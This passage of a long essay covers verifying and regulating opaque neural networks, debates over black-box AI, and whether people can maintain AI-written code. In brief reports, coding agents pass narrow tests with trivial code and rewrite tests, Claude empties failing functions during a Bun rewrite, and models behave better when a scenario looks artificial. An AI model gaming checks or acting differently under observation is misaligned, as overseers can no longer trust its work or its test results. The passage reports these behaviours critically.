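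Reluplex avoids most of them. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear equations and inequalities. At first it treats each unit's input and output as separate numbers that don't have to match. It then repairs the mismatches one at a time, and splits a unit into two cases only after repairing it five times. It also repeatedly calculates limits on the numbers, which often rule out one of the cases, as with the first unit above. In the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about a tenth of the units often settled all the others.

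Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, some on nearly all of the 45 networks and some on only one. These are six of them:

| Situation and required behaviour | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft distant and much slower: "clear of conflict" scores better than a fixed threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| Other aircraft directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (first version) | 42 | Proved for all | 7.8 hours |
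| The same (second version) | 42 | Proved for all | 3.5 hours |
| Other aircraft near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | Timed out |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Disproved | 11.1 hours |

For the last property, Reluplex found an encounter in which the network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already shown this kind of discrepancy, and the researchers planned to remove it by retraining. They would then have to run Reluplex again, because its proofs apply only to the exact weights it examined. The completed runs for all ten properties took about ten days of computing time in total.

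Another property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst choice when the other aircraft is distant and slow. It failed in 35 of 36 networks. The researchers later decided that this was acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice. If they are right, the proof may have failed because the property itself was wrong. Proving every stated property would still not show that the list of properties was complete.

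It also wasn't proved that aircraft following this advice avoid collisions. Each property concerns one piece of advice at one moment, while avoiding a collision depends on a series of advisories and on how both aircraft move. Katz and colleagues left that proof to future work. They also used rounded arithmetic. They checked for rounding errors and corrected large ones, but concede that this doesn't guarantee correct results.

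Researchers still build on the method, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) applies it to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. ACAS Xu itself still relies on lookup tables, according to *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026), which proposes shrinking the tables without a neural network by turning them into diagrams of yes-or-no decisions. So the ACAS Xu networks are good evidence of what people can prove about weights, but not an example of weights that a regulator has accepted.

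### What aviation authorities accept

The FAA has come closer to accepting a much less critical network. Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, wanted to use a small network to suggest cruising altitudes to pilots, in place of an algorithm that needed more computing power. The company chose a level D function, one whose failure would have only minor effects, and the pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion.

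Collins described the network and its intended operating conditions, the training data and procedure, and the test results. The FAA then agreed on how the company could show that the network meets the existing rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, call the project a "valuable pathfinder". It sets a precedent for systems whose advice a pilot can ignore, but not for systems that steer the aircraft.

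European policy has a similar limit. In 2024 guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) said it would at first consider only networks that are outside levels A and B and are trained before use on examples with known answers. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gives June 2026 as the target date for a joint international standard on machine learning in aviation. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the standard's first version covers only levels C and D because the drafting committee could not agree on guidance for the two highest levels, A and B.

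The authorities disagree about which evidence matters most. EASA wants developers to document the whole process, so that an investigator can trace each version of a network back to its data. The FAA worries that the joint standard emphasizes the process too much and the finished network too little. It wants measurements of the network, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when an input changes slightly. Regulators probably need both, because records of the process may help engineers find the cause of a failure, but even perfect records don't show how the network will behave in a new situation.

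The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, whose weights stay fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting, and its first approvals will cover only learned AI. A company may collect data in flight and retrain its network on the ground, but each new version must go through safety assurance before it enters service. Some companies that retrain their models every few hours could not work this way.

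When a network performs badly in service, the FAA expects the manufacturer to handle the problem through the same monitoring programme used for other equipment. EASA also wants the system to record data for accident investigators. The designer stays responsible. The FAA advises against calling AI a copilot, because such language suggests that the AI could be accountable.

Much of this was still provisional in late 2026. EASA proposed detailed specifications in November 2025, and a second proposal was to follow in 2026 (AIN, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, 2025). In June 2026 the agency published draft guidance, open for comment until August, that adds coverage of more advanced automation and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards instead of labelled examples (EASA, 2026). A US research report from the same month, *Safety Assurance for Artificial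 Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), concluded that aviation still needed new standards and certification processes for AI.

### Approving a medical device's next version in advance

Makers of medical devices generally have to apply again to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when they significantly change an approved device. This is awkward for makers who want to retrain a device's neural network regularly. The FDA therefore lets them include a "predetermined change control plan" in their first application. If the agency authorises the plan, they can make the changes it describes without applying again, as Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains. The current version of the guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025).

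A predetermined change control plan describes the intended changes, the method for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects, according to Vecchione in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*. For example, the maker of a network that detects fractures in X-rays might plan to retrain it with images from a new type of scanner. The plan could name the test images and the minimum scores, and require the maker to keep the old version if the new one falls short.

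The FDA therefore approves a procedure for producing weights that don't exist yet. This goes further than the FAA's policy of assuring every new version, and it makes the choice of tests very important. If a plan set a minimum only for overall accuracy, it would allow an update like the earlier one, which raised the score but got 400 cases wrong that the previous version got right, even if most of the 400 were fractures in children. A better plan would set separate minimums for such groups and compare the old and new versions image by image.

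### Advice to banks about their models

US bank regulators worry about "model risk", the harm that can follow when a bank relies on a wrong model or uses a model for the wrong purpose. On April 17, 2026, three agencies replaced the regulators' 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which they expect to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also withdrew several other documents, including a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

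Under the new guidance, banks should validate their models, have independent people challenge them, monitor them in use, and supervise outside suppliers, according to RegAlert's *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). RegAlert misleadingly calls these practices requirements. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the three agencies, states that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism", as quoted in RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026).

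The guidance also excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks over several steps. It applies to other AI models, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. It therefore covers a network that scores loan applications but not a language model that drafts letters to the applicants.

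### A person or a program as the fallback

The pilot who receives a suggested altitude has time to think about it and can keep flying at the old one. Cars rely more on the human fallback. Tesla's network, which replaced much of the company's hand-written driving code, steers the car itself, and the driver has to notice a mistake and take over. Fortune cited figures of about one critical intervention every 40 miles in cities, a rate at which the system needs the driver for normal operation and not only for rare failures.

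In a paper for a conference of aviation regulators, EASA (2026) warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It says regulators should also ask how the system alerts people, how they can override it, and whether anyone could realistically do what the design expects of them in an emergency.

The US report from June 2026 considers run-time assurance, in which a monitor checks the component while it operates and hands control to a simpler system if the component leaves agreed limits. This fallback is automatic, so it doesn't depend on anyone's attention. Engineers can write the monitor and the simpler system as ordinary code, which they can read even though they can't read the network.

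### The common conditions

The rules for these three industries differ a good deal in strength:

| Industry | Substitute for inspection | Control of changes | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Tests and measurements of the network, records of data and training, sometimes proofs | New safety assurance for every version | Case-by-case agreements in the US, detailed European rules still proposals |
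| Medical devices | Tests that the FDA reviews | New application, or a plan that the FDA authorised in advance | Guidance in use |
| Banking | Validation, independent challenge and monitoring | The bank's own procedures, including oversight of suppliers | Guidance that the agencies don't enforce |

These industries still accept opaque components on similar conditions. An altitude adviser or a fracture detector has a single, bounded task, so people can say in advance which answers would be wrong. Its weights stay the same between updates, so the tests apply to the version in use. Someone other than the developers, either at an authority or in another part of the bank, examines the evidence. In aviation at least, people also plan what to do when the component is wrong or has to be switched off.

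General-purpose language models fit these conditions badly. Their users choose the task and can change it at any moment. Katz and colleagues could write "directly ahead" and "never clear of conflict" as inequalities because each of their networks took five numbers as input and produced five as output. Nobody knows how to write "gives no harmful advice" in that form for every possible conversation. A customer who rents a model may also receive a new version without requesting it, and earlier tests then no longer apply. Switching the model off is easy, but a person checking for mistakes must judge whole paragraphs or programs instead of a single altitude. The bank guidance excludes such models, and EASA listed them among the emerging technologies for discussion at its AI conference in September 2026.

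These objections apply more to open-ended use than to the models themselves. An airline could use a fixed version of a language model to sort maintenance reports into twelve categories, test it on thousands of old reports, and send doubtful cases to a mechanic. That would meet the conditions about as well as a specialised network does.

A company can also keep the opaque component out of the product. Under the approach EASA describes, an AI tool may not need its own approval if people fully and independently verify everything it produces. Engineers could then have a language model write flight software as ordinary code, and trace each line to a requirement as they would for a colleague's code. The FAA holds companies responsible for their products in either case, so the engineers would still have to do all that checking.

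## Is it reasonable to rely on components nobody understands?

Regulators in aviation, medicine and banking accept some networks that no one can read, but this doesn't show that the regulators are right. The best-known defence is that such networks are like drugs that work for unknown reasons. Critics reply that a readable program would often do just as well, or that unexplained parts become dangerous as their number grows.

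### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone could explain how it relieves pain. They have given patients lithium to stabilise their moods for half a century, and why it works is still uncertain. The philosopher Alex John London argues from such cases that hospitals may also use networks nobody can explain. His argument has three premises:

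1. It is reasonable to use a treatment that works in good trials, even if no one knows how it works.
2. In medicine, trial results are often more reliable than theories about why a treatment should work.
3. A network that has passed good tests on a particular task is like such a treatment.

If he is right, a hospital that insists on a readable but less accurate program harms its patients. Suppose a network finds 95 of every 100 tumours and a readable program finds 90. Among 1,000 patients with tumours, the readable program would miss 50 more than the network.

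London has good evidence for the second premise. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this made the cancer less likely to return, until trials showed the theory was false. Experts' confidence in their own judgement is also a poor guide. London writes in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that professionals routinely overestimate how well they diagnose and predict, and underestimate statistical methods.

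The third premise is the weakest. A drug trial gives the drug to some patients and compares their outcomes with those of other patients, whereas a test of a network may only compare its answers with old records. In one well-known case, a network predicted which pneumonia patients would die more accurately than the alternatives, but it rated patients with asthma as safer than average. Hospitals had usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care had saved many of them. A test on old records would have confirmed the rating, but a hospital that used the rating to assign intensive care would have turned away the patients who needed it most. The researchers, Rich Caruana and colleagues, preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

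London replies that the network correctly predicted what its data could show, which is who dies under the usual treatment. That is true, but someone still had to notice that a hospital would be asking a different question, and this is easier to notice with a readable model. As a further safeguard, London would allow a network only for the exact task on which people have tested it, and he wants trials that measure what happens to patients when doctors use it. His argument is convincing under these conditions, but a network that has only scored well on old records doesn't meet them.

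A review of the medical debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation.

### People are opaque too

A judge who refuses bail can give reasons, but they may not be why she refused. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, review evidence that people often make up their reasons after they decide. A loan officer, for example, may mostly be responding to how well the applicant is dressed. Zerilli and colleagues suspect that critics hold machines to a higher standard than people. They support a right to an explanation, but think it should offer the kind of reasons people give one another rather than describe the program's inner workings.

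Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, restates this as an argument with two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and if so, it is a mistake to demand more transparency from AI. Hill rejects the second premise because people's hidden reasoning is similar from one person to the next, and long experience has shown roughly what it leads to. The hidden workings of AI systems vary with their data and design, and they change quickly. A supervisor knows which prejudices to look for in a loan officer, but a network might discriminate in ways that no one has seen before.

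Hill is too generous when he calls human reasoning safe, but he only needs to show that it is more predictable than opaque AI. He concedes that this difference might disappear if there were one kind of opaque AI that changed slowly and had been observed for a long time. He therefore objects mainly to unfamiliar systems, and his objection might not apply to an old, stable network.

The first premise also leaves out that engineers can test a network in ways nobody can test a judge. They can give it a million loan applications, or the same application twice with only the applicant's sex changed. But a faulty network makes the same mistake at every branch of a bank, whereas loan officers have different faults, so an applicant rejected by one can try another.

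Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people demand more explanation from algorithms than from people because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide (reported in Young, 2022). That may be why the double standard is popular, but Hill's reason could still justify it.

### Readable models that are just as accurate

London's argument matters most where the opaque network is more accurate than any model people can read. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that for many important decisions a readable model is at least as accurate. If so, people often don't face the choice between accuracy and understanding that Karpathy expected. Her claim is mainly about structured data, meaning tables whose columns stand for something, such as age or income. She says simple and complex models usually do about equally well on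 such data once someone has prepared it properly.

One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 factors into account. On data from Broward County, Florida, these rules for predicting an arrest within two years were about as accurate:

```
if age is 18-20 and sex is male: predict arrest
else if age is 21-23 and 2-3 prior offences: predict arrest
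else if more than 3 prior offences: predict arrest
else: predict no arrest
```

An algorithm called CORELS, which Rudin helped to develop, found the rules in the data. It looks for the list with the lowest value of

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, each extra rule has to remove at least one percentage point of error. A list of three rules with 35 percent errors would score 0.38, which is better than the 0.40 for a list of ten rules with 30 percent errors. Finding the best list can take an enormous amount of computation, but CORELS needed less than a minute for the Florida data.

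Short rules also give clerks fewer chances to make mistakes. If clerks enter 1 percent of answers wrongly, about 73 percent of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one error.

COMPAS is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because experts designed it without machine learning, and Rudin says that people could probably understand it if the company published it. The comparison shows that courts don't need a secret program, but it doesn't show that a few rules can replace a neural network.

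A 2018 competition is better evidence. The credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicts who will fail to repay a loan, and then to explain it. Readable models did as well as the black boxes, and one that Rudin helped build won a prize.

Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records going back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent. Because the model was readable, the team could interpret its results to find and correct mistakes in the data, which made the predictions significantly more accurate.

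Her explanation for such results is that many different models usually fit a limited amount of data almost equally well. If there are enough of these models, at least one is probably simple. This is a reason to look for a readable model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists for a given task.

Rudin describes a network that compares parts of a photograph with parts of its training images. It might identify a clay-coloured sparrow because the head resembles a typical sparrow's head. The network was about as accurate as the ordinary networks it was based on. A user can see which heads it matched, but it still uses ordinary weights to calculate how similar they are, so an engineer couldn't correct that calculation by reading it. None of Rudin's main examples involves translating or writing text, and neural networks have no readable alternative of similar quality for those tasks.

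As a compromise, companies often offer a second model that explains the black box's answers afterwards. Rudin objects that an explanation matching the black box 90 percent of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even approximate explanations can make doctors who work with AI more accurate.

Rudin suggests forbidding black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. Her milder proposal would only require sellers to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. This rule seems hard to object to, since it would replace a general argument about trade-offs with a measurement, though someone would have to check that the seller had really tried to build an accurate readable model.

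### Intellectual debt

Relying on one unexplained component may be tolerable even if relying on a hundred is not. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain calls the gap between knowing that something works and knowing why "intellectual debt". In Zittrain (2022), *Intellectual Debt*, a later version of a 2019 essay, he worries about how these debts add up, though he accepts that they are often worth taking on and says that only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody could explain it.

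Zittrain writes that as unexplained drugs multiply, the number of tests for harmful interactions "must scale exponentially", and he expects the same problem with machine learning. The number grows that fast if combinations of every size need testing, but much more slowly if only pairs cause trouble. Among n components there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs and 2ⁿ − n − 1 combinations of two or more. Ten components form 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations, while twenty form 190 pairs and 1,048,555 combinations.

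Engineers also don't have to test every combination of readable programs, because they can often see from the code that two of them never use the same data. If two programs do exchange data, reading the code can show what each will do with it. With neural networks, engineers can see which ones exchange data but have to test what each does with it. This difference is a better reason to worry about opaque components than the exponential formula.

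Zittrain's most vivid example involves two very simple programs. In 2011 a used biology book was on sale at Amazon for more than 1.7 million dollars. One seller kept setting its price at 99.83 percent of a rival's, and the rival kept setting its own at 127.059 percent of the first seller's. Each round therefore multiplied the price by

0.9983 × 1.27059 ≈ 1.268

At that rate, a 100-dollar book passes 1.7 million dollars after 41 rounds. So components that anyone could understand can also interact badly. But the biologist Michael Eisen worked out both rules from a few days of prices. If two networks had set the prices, he would have seen the same rise, but there might have been no such rule to find.

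Zittrain wants society to keep a "balance sheet" of the places where it relies on unexplained answers, and wants academics to have access to widely used algorithms and their data. Nobody had such a record for the models trained on LAION-5B. A record would show people where to look when a component turned out to be faulty, though it wouldn't explain the component's answers.

### Programs nobody understood in 1972

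People depended on incomprehensible software long before they depended on neural networks. Weizenbaum (1972), in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, complained that governments and armed forces relied on "enormous patchworks of programming techniques" that rested on no theory anyone could explain. His examples included systems that selected targets in Vietnam. He contrasted them with Mathlab, a mathematics program. Apart from programming errors, anyone who disputed Mathlab's answer had to dispute a mathematical theory, whereas critics of the patchworks had no theory to dispute.

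Weizenbaum returned to the subject in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. In a passage that the blogger Natalie quotes, he rejects the belief that people can program only what they thoroughly understand, and says that programming is usually experimental.

His student Ronni Rosenberg made the idea more precise in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (1980), which argues that whether a system is incomprehensible depends on who needs to understand it and for what purpose. An airline's booking system may be clear to the clerks who use it but baffling to the analysts who have to change it. Similarly, a pilot can know enough about an altitude adviser to use it safely even though its maintainers can't read its weights.

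Weizenbaum meant his examples as a warning, though they could also be read as evidence that society has lived with incomprehensible programs for half a century and can live with opaque networks too. He thought responsibility had "altogether evaporated" (quoted in Rosenberg) because no one answered for the machine's output.

The programs he described also consisted of code that people could still read. In 2012 a routine software update at the Royal Bank of Scotland went wrong, and millions of customers couldn't withdraw money or make payments. According to Zittrain, one man spent a weekend in jail because he couldn't pay his bail. The bank needed days to work out what had happened and repair the data, but its engineers had code to read. Old software therefore shows that organisations can survive a long time without understanding their programs, but it is weaker evidence about programs that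 nobody could understand even after a disaster.

### What accepted networks can prove

The networks in service today are the ones that worked. If companies try 100 networks and withdraw 40 within a year, anyone who then looks at those still in use will find 60 successes and no failures.

In medicine the failures are on record. London notes that about nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and that half of those that reach the last stage of trials fail. The success of approved drugs is therefore good evidence that trials can pick out the few safe ones, but poor evidence that unexplained substances are safe in general. Likewise, a good record among accepted networks is mainly evidence that the tests they passed work, and little evidence about a network that hasn't passed comparable tests.

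How much a test can prove is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that a tester draws n cases at random from those a component will meet, and the component gets all of them right. If it really failed in a share p of cases, the chance of such a clean result would be

(1 − p)ⁿ

This chance is 5 percent when p is about 3/n. After 3,000 clean cases, the tester can therefore be fairly confident that the component fails less than once in 1,000 cases. Showing that it fails less than once in a million cases takes 3 million clean cases. The calculation doesn't depend on how the component works, so London is right that test results can justify trust without an explanation. But the test cases have to be a random sample of those the component will handle in use.

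A hospital can collect a reasonable sample of cases for a network that finds fractures, but nobody can do so for a general-purpose language model, because its users will think of new requests next year. The stakes may differ too, since an error rate that is fine for online advertisements could be intolerable for bail decisions. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) points out that the field developed essentially for low-stakes tasks such as recognising handwriting and placing those advertisements.

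Even a good sample of inputs goes out of date. Rudin cites a network for X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which described the machine rather than the patient. Such a network could do well at one hospital and badly at another with different equipment. During wildfires in California in 2018, Google displayed air-quality ratings from a company's machine-learning model, which rated the air "good" while people were finding ash on their cars, and outsiders can't tell why. Attackers also choose inputs deliberately. Zittrain describes MIT students who altered a photograph of a cat so slightly that people saw no difference, but Google's network identified it as guacamole.

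A tester who wants the component to pass may also choose easy cases or stop after a lucky run. Rudin compares companies that sell black boxes to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, because the companies profit from the product and don't necessarily suffer from its mistakes. Even an honest, independent tester of language models faces a problem that doesn't arise with drugs, because signs that a scenario is artificial can improve the models' behaviour, as in the blackmail test of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

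The record of accepted networks shows that people don't have to understand every component they rely on. It also supports relying on another unreadable component if that component does one bounded task, works in conditions like those of its tests, and has passed checks by people with nothing to gain from approving it. It doesn't support the same trust in a general-purpose model, for which nobody can draw a representative sample of inputs, or in a system of fifty networks that engineers have tested only one at a time.

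The precedent of neural networks only partly supports relying on AI-written code that no one has read. If independent testers run such a program on enough representative cases, they have as much reason to trust it as they would have to trust a network with the same results. But people accept unreadable networks for speech and translation because no readable program does those jobs as well. A company can't give that reason for leaving AI-written code unread, since reading the code wouldn't make it less accurate.

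## Can people still maintain code that AI has written?

People can read and correct AI-written code, which they can't do with a network's weights. In the best experiment so far, programmers changed code that others had written with AI help about as easily as code written without it. But AI systems now write code much faster than people can read it, and some companies have stopped reading it.

### How much code AI writes

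According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its codebase in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Other companies have given lower figures. Microsoft, Meta and Google have announced that AI generated roughly a third of their new code, according to *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025). All these companies did their own counting, may have used different methods, and have an interest in making AI look useful. An outside study in the journal *Science* estimated that AI had written about 29 percent of Python functions from the United States on the code-sharing site GitHub, Fortune (2026) reports.

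### Products whose makers don't read the code

In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) describes a product that his team at OpenAI built without writing any code by hand. The company's coding agent, Codex, wrote about a million lines in five months, including the tests and internal tools. Hundreds of people at OpenAI have used the product. Engineers may review the agent's changes but don't have to, and other agents do almost all of the reviewing.

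Three engineers directed this work at first. A million lines in five months is about 46,000 lines a week. If a careful reader manages 300 lines an hour, each of the three would have needed about 50 hours a week just to read the new code. The team later grew to seven, which would cut that to about 22 hours each.

Codex copies patterns in the existing code, including bad ones. The engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop", but could not keep up. They then wrote down rules for good code, and background agents now search for violations and propose corrections, most of which a person can review in under a minute. The engineers also required each part of the product to be built in layers, and automatic checks reject code that connects two layers in a forbidden way. People therefore still choose the design, even though they don't read most of the agents' code.

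Lopopolo admits that nobody on the team knows how well the structure will hold up over years. Five months is too short to tell.

StrongDM, a software company, started an AI team in July 2025 whose two rules are that people must not write code and must not review it (McCarthy, 2026, *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*). StrongDM's *Techniques* compares the code to "opaque weights whose correctness is inferred exclusively from externally observable behavior". The company has chosen to judge code only by its behavior, as engineers have to do with a neural network, even though people could read the code.

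The team soon found that ordinary tests were not enough. An agent could pass a narrow test with a program that always answers "true", and it could rewrite tests stored next to the code. So the team began to write scenarios, which describe something a user wants to accomplish, and often kept them outside the codebase, much as researchers keep test examples out of a network's training data. A language model can judge the results, and the team measures

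satisfaction = runs that probably satisfied the user / all runs

It also built imitations of outside services such as Slack and Google Docs, so it could run thousands of scenarios an hour without overloading the real ones.

Keeping the scenarios away from the agent is a sensible precaution, but the scenarios still have to be a fair sample of what customers will do, and the model that judges the results may be wrong. McCarthy's account is good evidence that a team can work this way for some months, but he gives no failure rates, so we can't tell how reliable the software is.

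### Half a million lines in eleven days

Bun is a widely used program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used Claude to translate Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust. Many of Bun's crashes came from mistakes in handling memory, and Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes before the program can run.

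The Zig version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked on the translation at once, and Sumner merged the result after 11 days. At 300 lines an hour, reading the original alone would take

535,496 / 300 ≈ 1,785 hours

or about 45 working weeks for one person. The Rust version had grown to about 780,000 lines by July, which would take 2,600 hours, or 65 weeks. Ten people could read it in six and a half weeks, so a company could afford to do so, but they would need about four times as long as Claude took to write the first version. At its fastest, Claude wrote 1,300 lines a minute, so each minute of its work would have taken a person more than four hours to read.

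Sumner mostly relied on other checks. Bun already had tests, with more than a million individual checks, that worked regardless of the language Bun was written in. Two more copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw only the change, without the first copy's reasoning, and had instructions to assume that the change was wrong. Sumner watched the process, checked that the reviewers were catching real discrepancies, and read much of the old and new code side by side.

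When Sumner noticed a recurring mistake, he changed the instructions instead of correcting the code. For example, Claude once made parts of the program compile by emptying the functions that caused errors, and added long comments to justify such workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

The translation caused 19 known regressions, all since fixed, while the new version fixes 128 bugs that were present in the last Zig release. One regression came from a line that checked whether an operation had worked. Zig always carries out the operation inside such a check, but the Rust version used a kind of check that the compiler leaves out of the released program, along with everything inside it. The operation added a file to a list that Bun uses to update web pages during development, so updates failed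 in some released versions but worked in the debugging version.

Another regression occurred because Claude set the size of a block of memory to 64, where the original used at least 2,048. This lowered the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the limit. A comment in the code accurately described the new value as a stand-in, but the value still passed review and testing.

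Both faults were in a few lines that a programmer could read and correct, like the wrong allowance in the tax program. The rewrite therefore shows that people can still maintain AI-written code by reading it, at least when they know roughly where to look.

Sumner's translation from Zig to Rust was also an unusually favourable case. The old program showed what the new one should do, the tests already existed, and he asked the AI to keep the original structure. He says anyone who understands the Zig code will understand the Rust code, and his side-by-side examples support this. A team that asks an agent for a new program has no earlier version to compare it with.

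Claude Code has run on the new version since June. The programmer Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in his own copy. According to Sumner, "barely anyone noticed" the change, which is good evidence that the program works but little evidence of how easy it will be to maintain.

### Is the code itself harder to change?

Borg and colleagues tested this directly with 151 participants, nearly all professional programmers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second phase, new participants each received one of the resulting programs at random and extended it without AI.

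The people in the second phase took about the same time whether or not the earlier programmer had used AI, and the quality of their code did not differ significantly. Borg and colleagues measured quality partly with a score that deducts points for more than 25 known problems, such as needlessly complicated functions. Borg works for the company that sells this score, but the time measurements don't depend on it. In the first phase, AI users finished in 30.7 percent less time at the median, and this did not create extra work for the next programmer.

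The experiment took place in late 2024, before coding agents were common. Participants used assistants that completed lines or answered questions, so they probably knew their own code much better than the OpenAI engineers know theirs. In both groups, the programmers in the second phase were also new to the code. The experiment can therefore show whether AI made the code harder for a newcomer to change, but not what happens when the people responsible for a program are no longer familiar with it.

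Newer benchmarks require agents to change the same program repeatedly. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight steps. At each step, the agent had to extend its own earlier code to meet new requirements. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed every test at only 14.8 percent of the steps, and no model completed a whole problem without a mistake.

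The researchers also measured what they call structural erosion, the tendency to pile new logic into functions that are already complicated. They gave each function a mass,

mass = complexity × √(number of lines)

where complexity is the number of independent paths through the function, roughly one more than the number of decisions in it. Then

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions

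Suppose a program has one function with complexity 20 and 100 lines, and ten with complexity 4 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 20 × 10 = 200, and each small one has 4 × 5 = 20, so erosion, the large function's share of the total mass, is 200/400 = 0.5. If an agent adds a feature by extending the large function to complexity 30 and 144 lines, its mass becomes 30 × 12 = 360 and erosion rises to 0.64. If the agent instead writes three more functions the size of the small ones, erosion falls to 0.43.

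Agents often chose the first way. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7 let the program's main function grow from 38 lines to 240, partly by writing nearly identical branches for seven options. Erosion rose in 77 percent of the agents' runs, compared with 53 percent of the histories of 473 open-source projects. It averaged 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in the projects. On average, 44 percent of the lines in the agents' code were duplicates or matched a list of wasteful patterns, compared with 19 percent in the projects.

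But these agents were told only to solve the problem. When Orlanski and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a list of bad habits to avoid, its average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, well below that of the open-source projects. The share of steps at which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8 to 9.2 percent, and the list mostly did not stop the code from getting worse with each step. So the quality of AI-written code depends partly on what people ask for, and asking for tidier code may make it somewhat less correct.

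Erosion describes the structure of code, and the researchers did not ask anyone to maintain these programs. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how agents' changes affect later maintenance, though agents also did that maintenance. They took 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. Five coding systems, each with two language models, carried out the second and third changes twice, starting once from the human developers' earlier changes and once from their own.

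In one sequence, an agent made a mistake in splitting text into lines. When it started the next task from its own code, it reused the faulty logic and failed, but it solved the same task when it started from the developers' code. Over 1,996 such comparisons, agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often from their own code. The gap was 14 points when a solution also had to pass the tests for all the earlier changes. These are the success rates on that stricter measure, in percent:

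| State of the agent's own earlier code | Comparisons | Starting from developers' code | Starting from its own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7 | 1.9 |
| Passed earlier tests | 647 | 54.3 | 56.6 |

When an agent's earlier code worked, it was as good a starting point as the developers' code. Pan and colleagues conclude that agents burden later work mainly by leaving faults unrepaired, and much less by how they write code. None of the six properties that Pan and colleagues measured, including the size and complexity of the earlier change, predicted when an agent would do worse starting from its own working code.

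The agents never saw the tests that their earlier code had failed. A company that runs its old tests after every change would catch many of these faults, so its agents might leave fewer. The cases in the second row were also easier, as the success rates from the developers' code show. The projects were small, with a median of 1,744 lines, and three changes may be too few for messy code to cause trouble. *SWE-CI* (2026), which follows code through longer sequences of changes, reports that 20 models still struggled to avoid regressions.

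These results may also not carry over to people, because the agents in both experiments described in detail here started each task with no memory of the last one. They had no understanding of the code to lose, whereas a human maintainer who has kept up with a program can work much faster than one who hasn't.

### How much of it people still review

Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which colleagues can read and comment on before it is merged into the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. Ten months later, the company was close to that goal and labelled about 90 percent of its pull requests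 as AI-authored.

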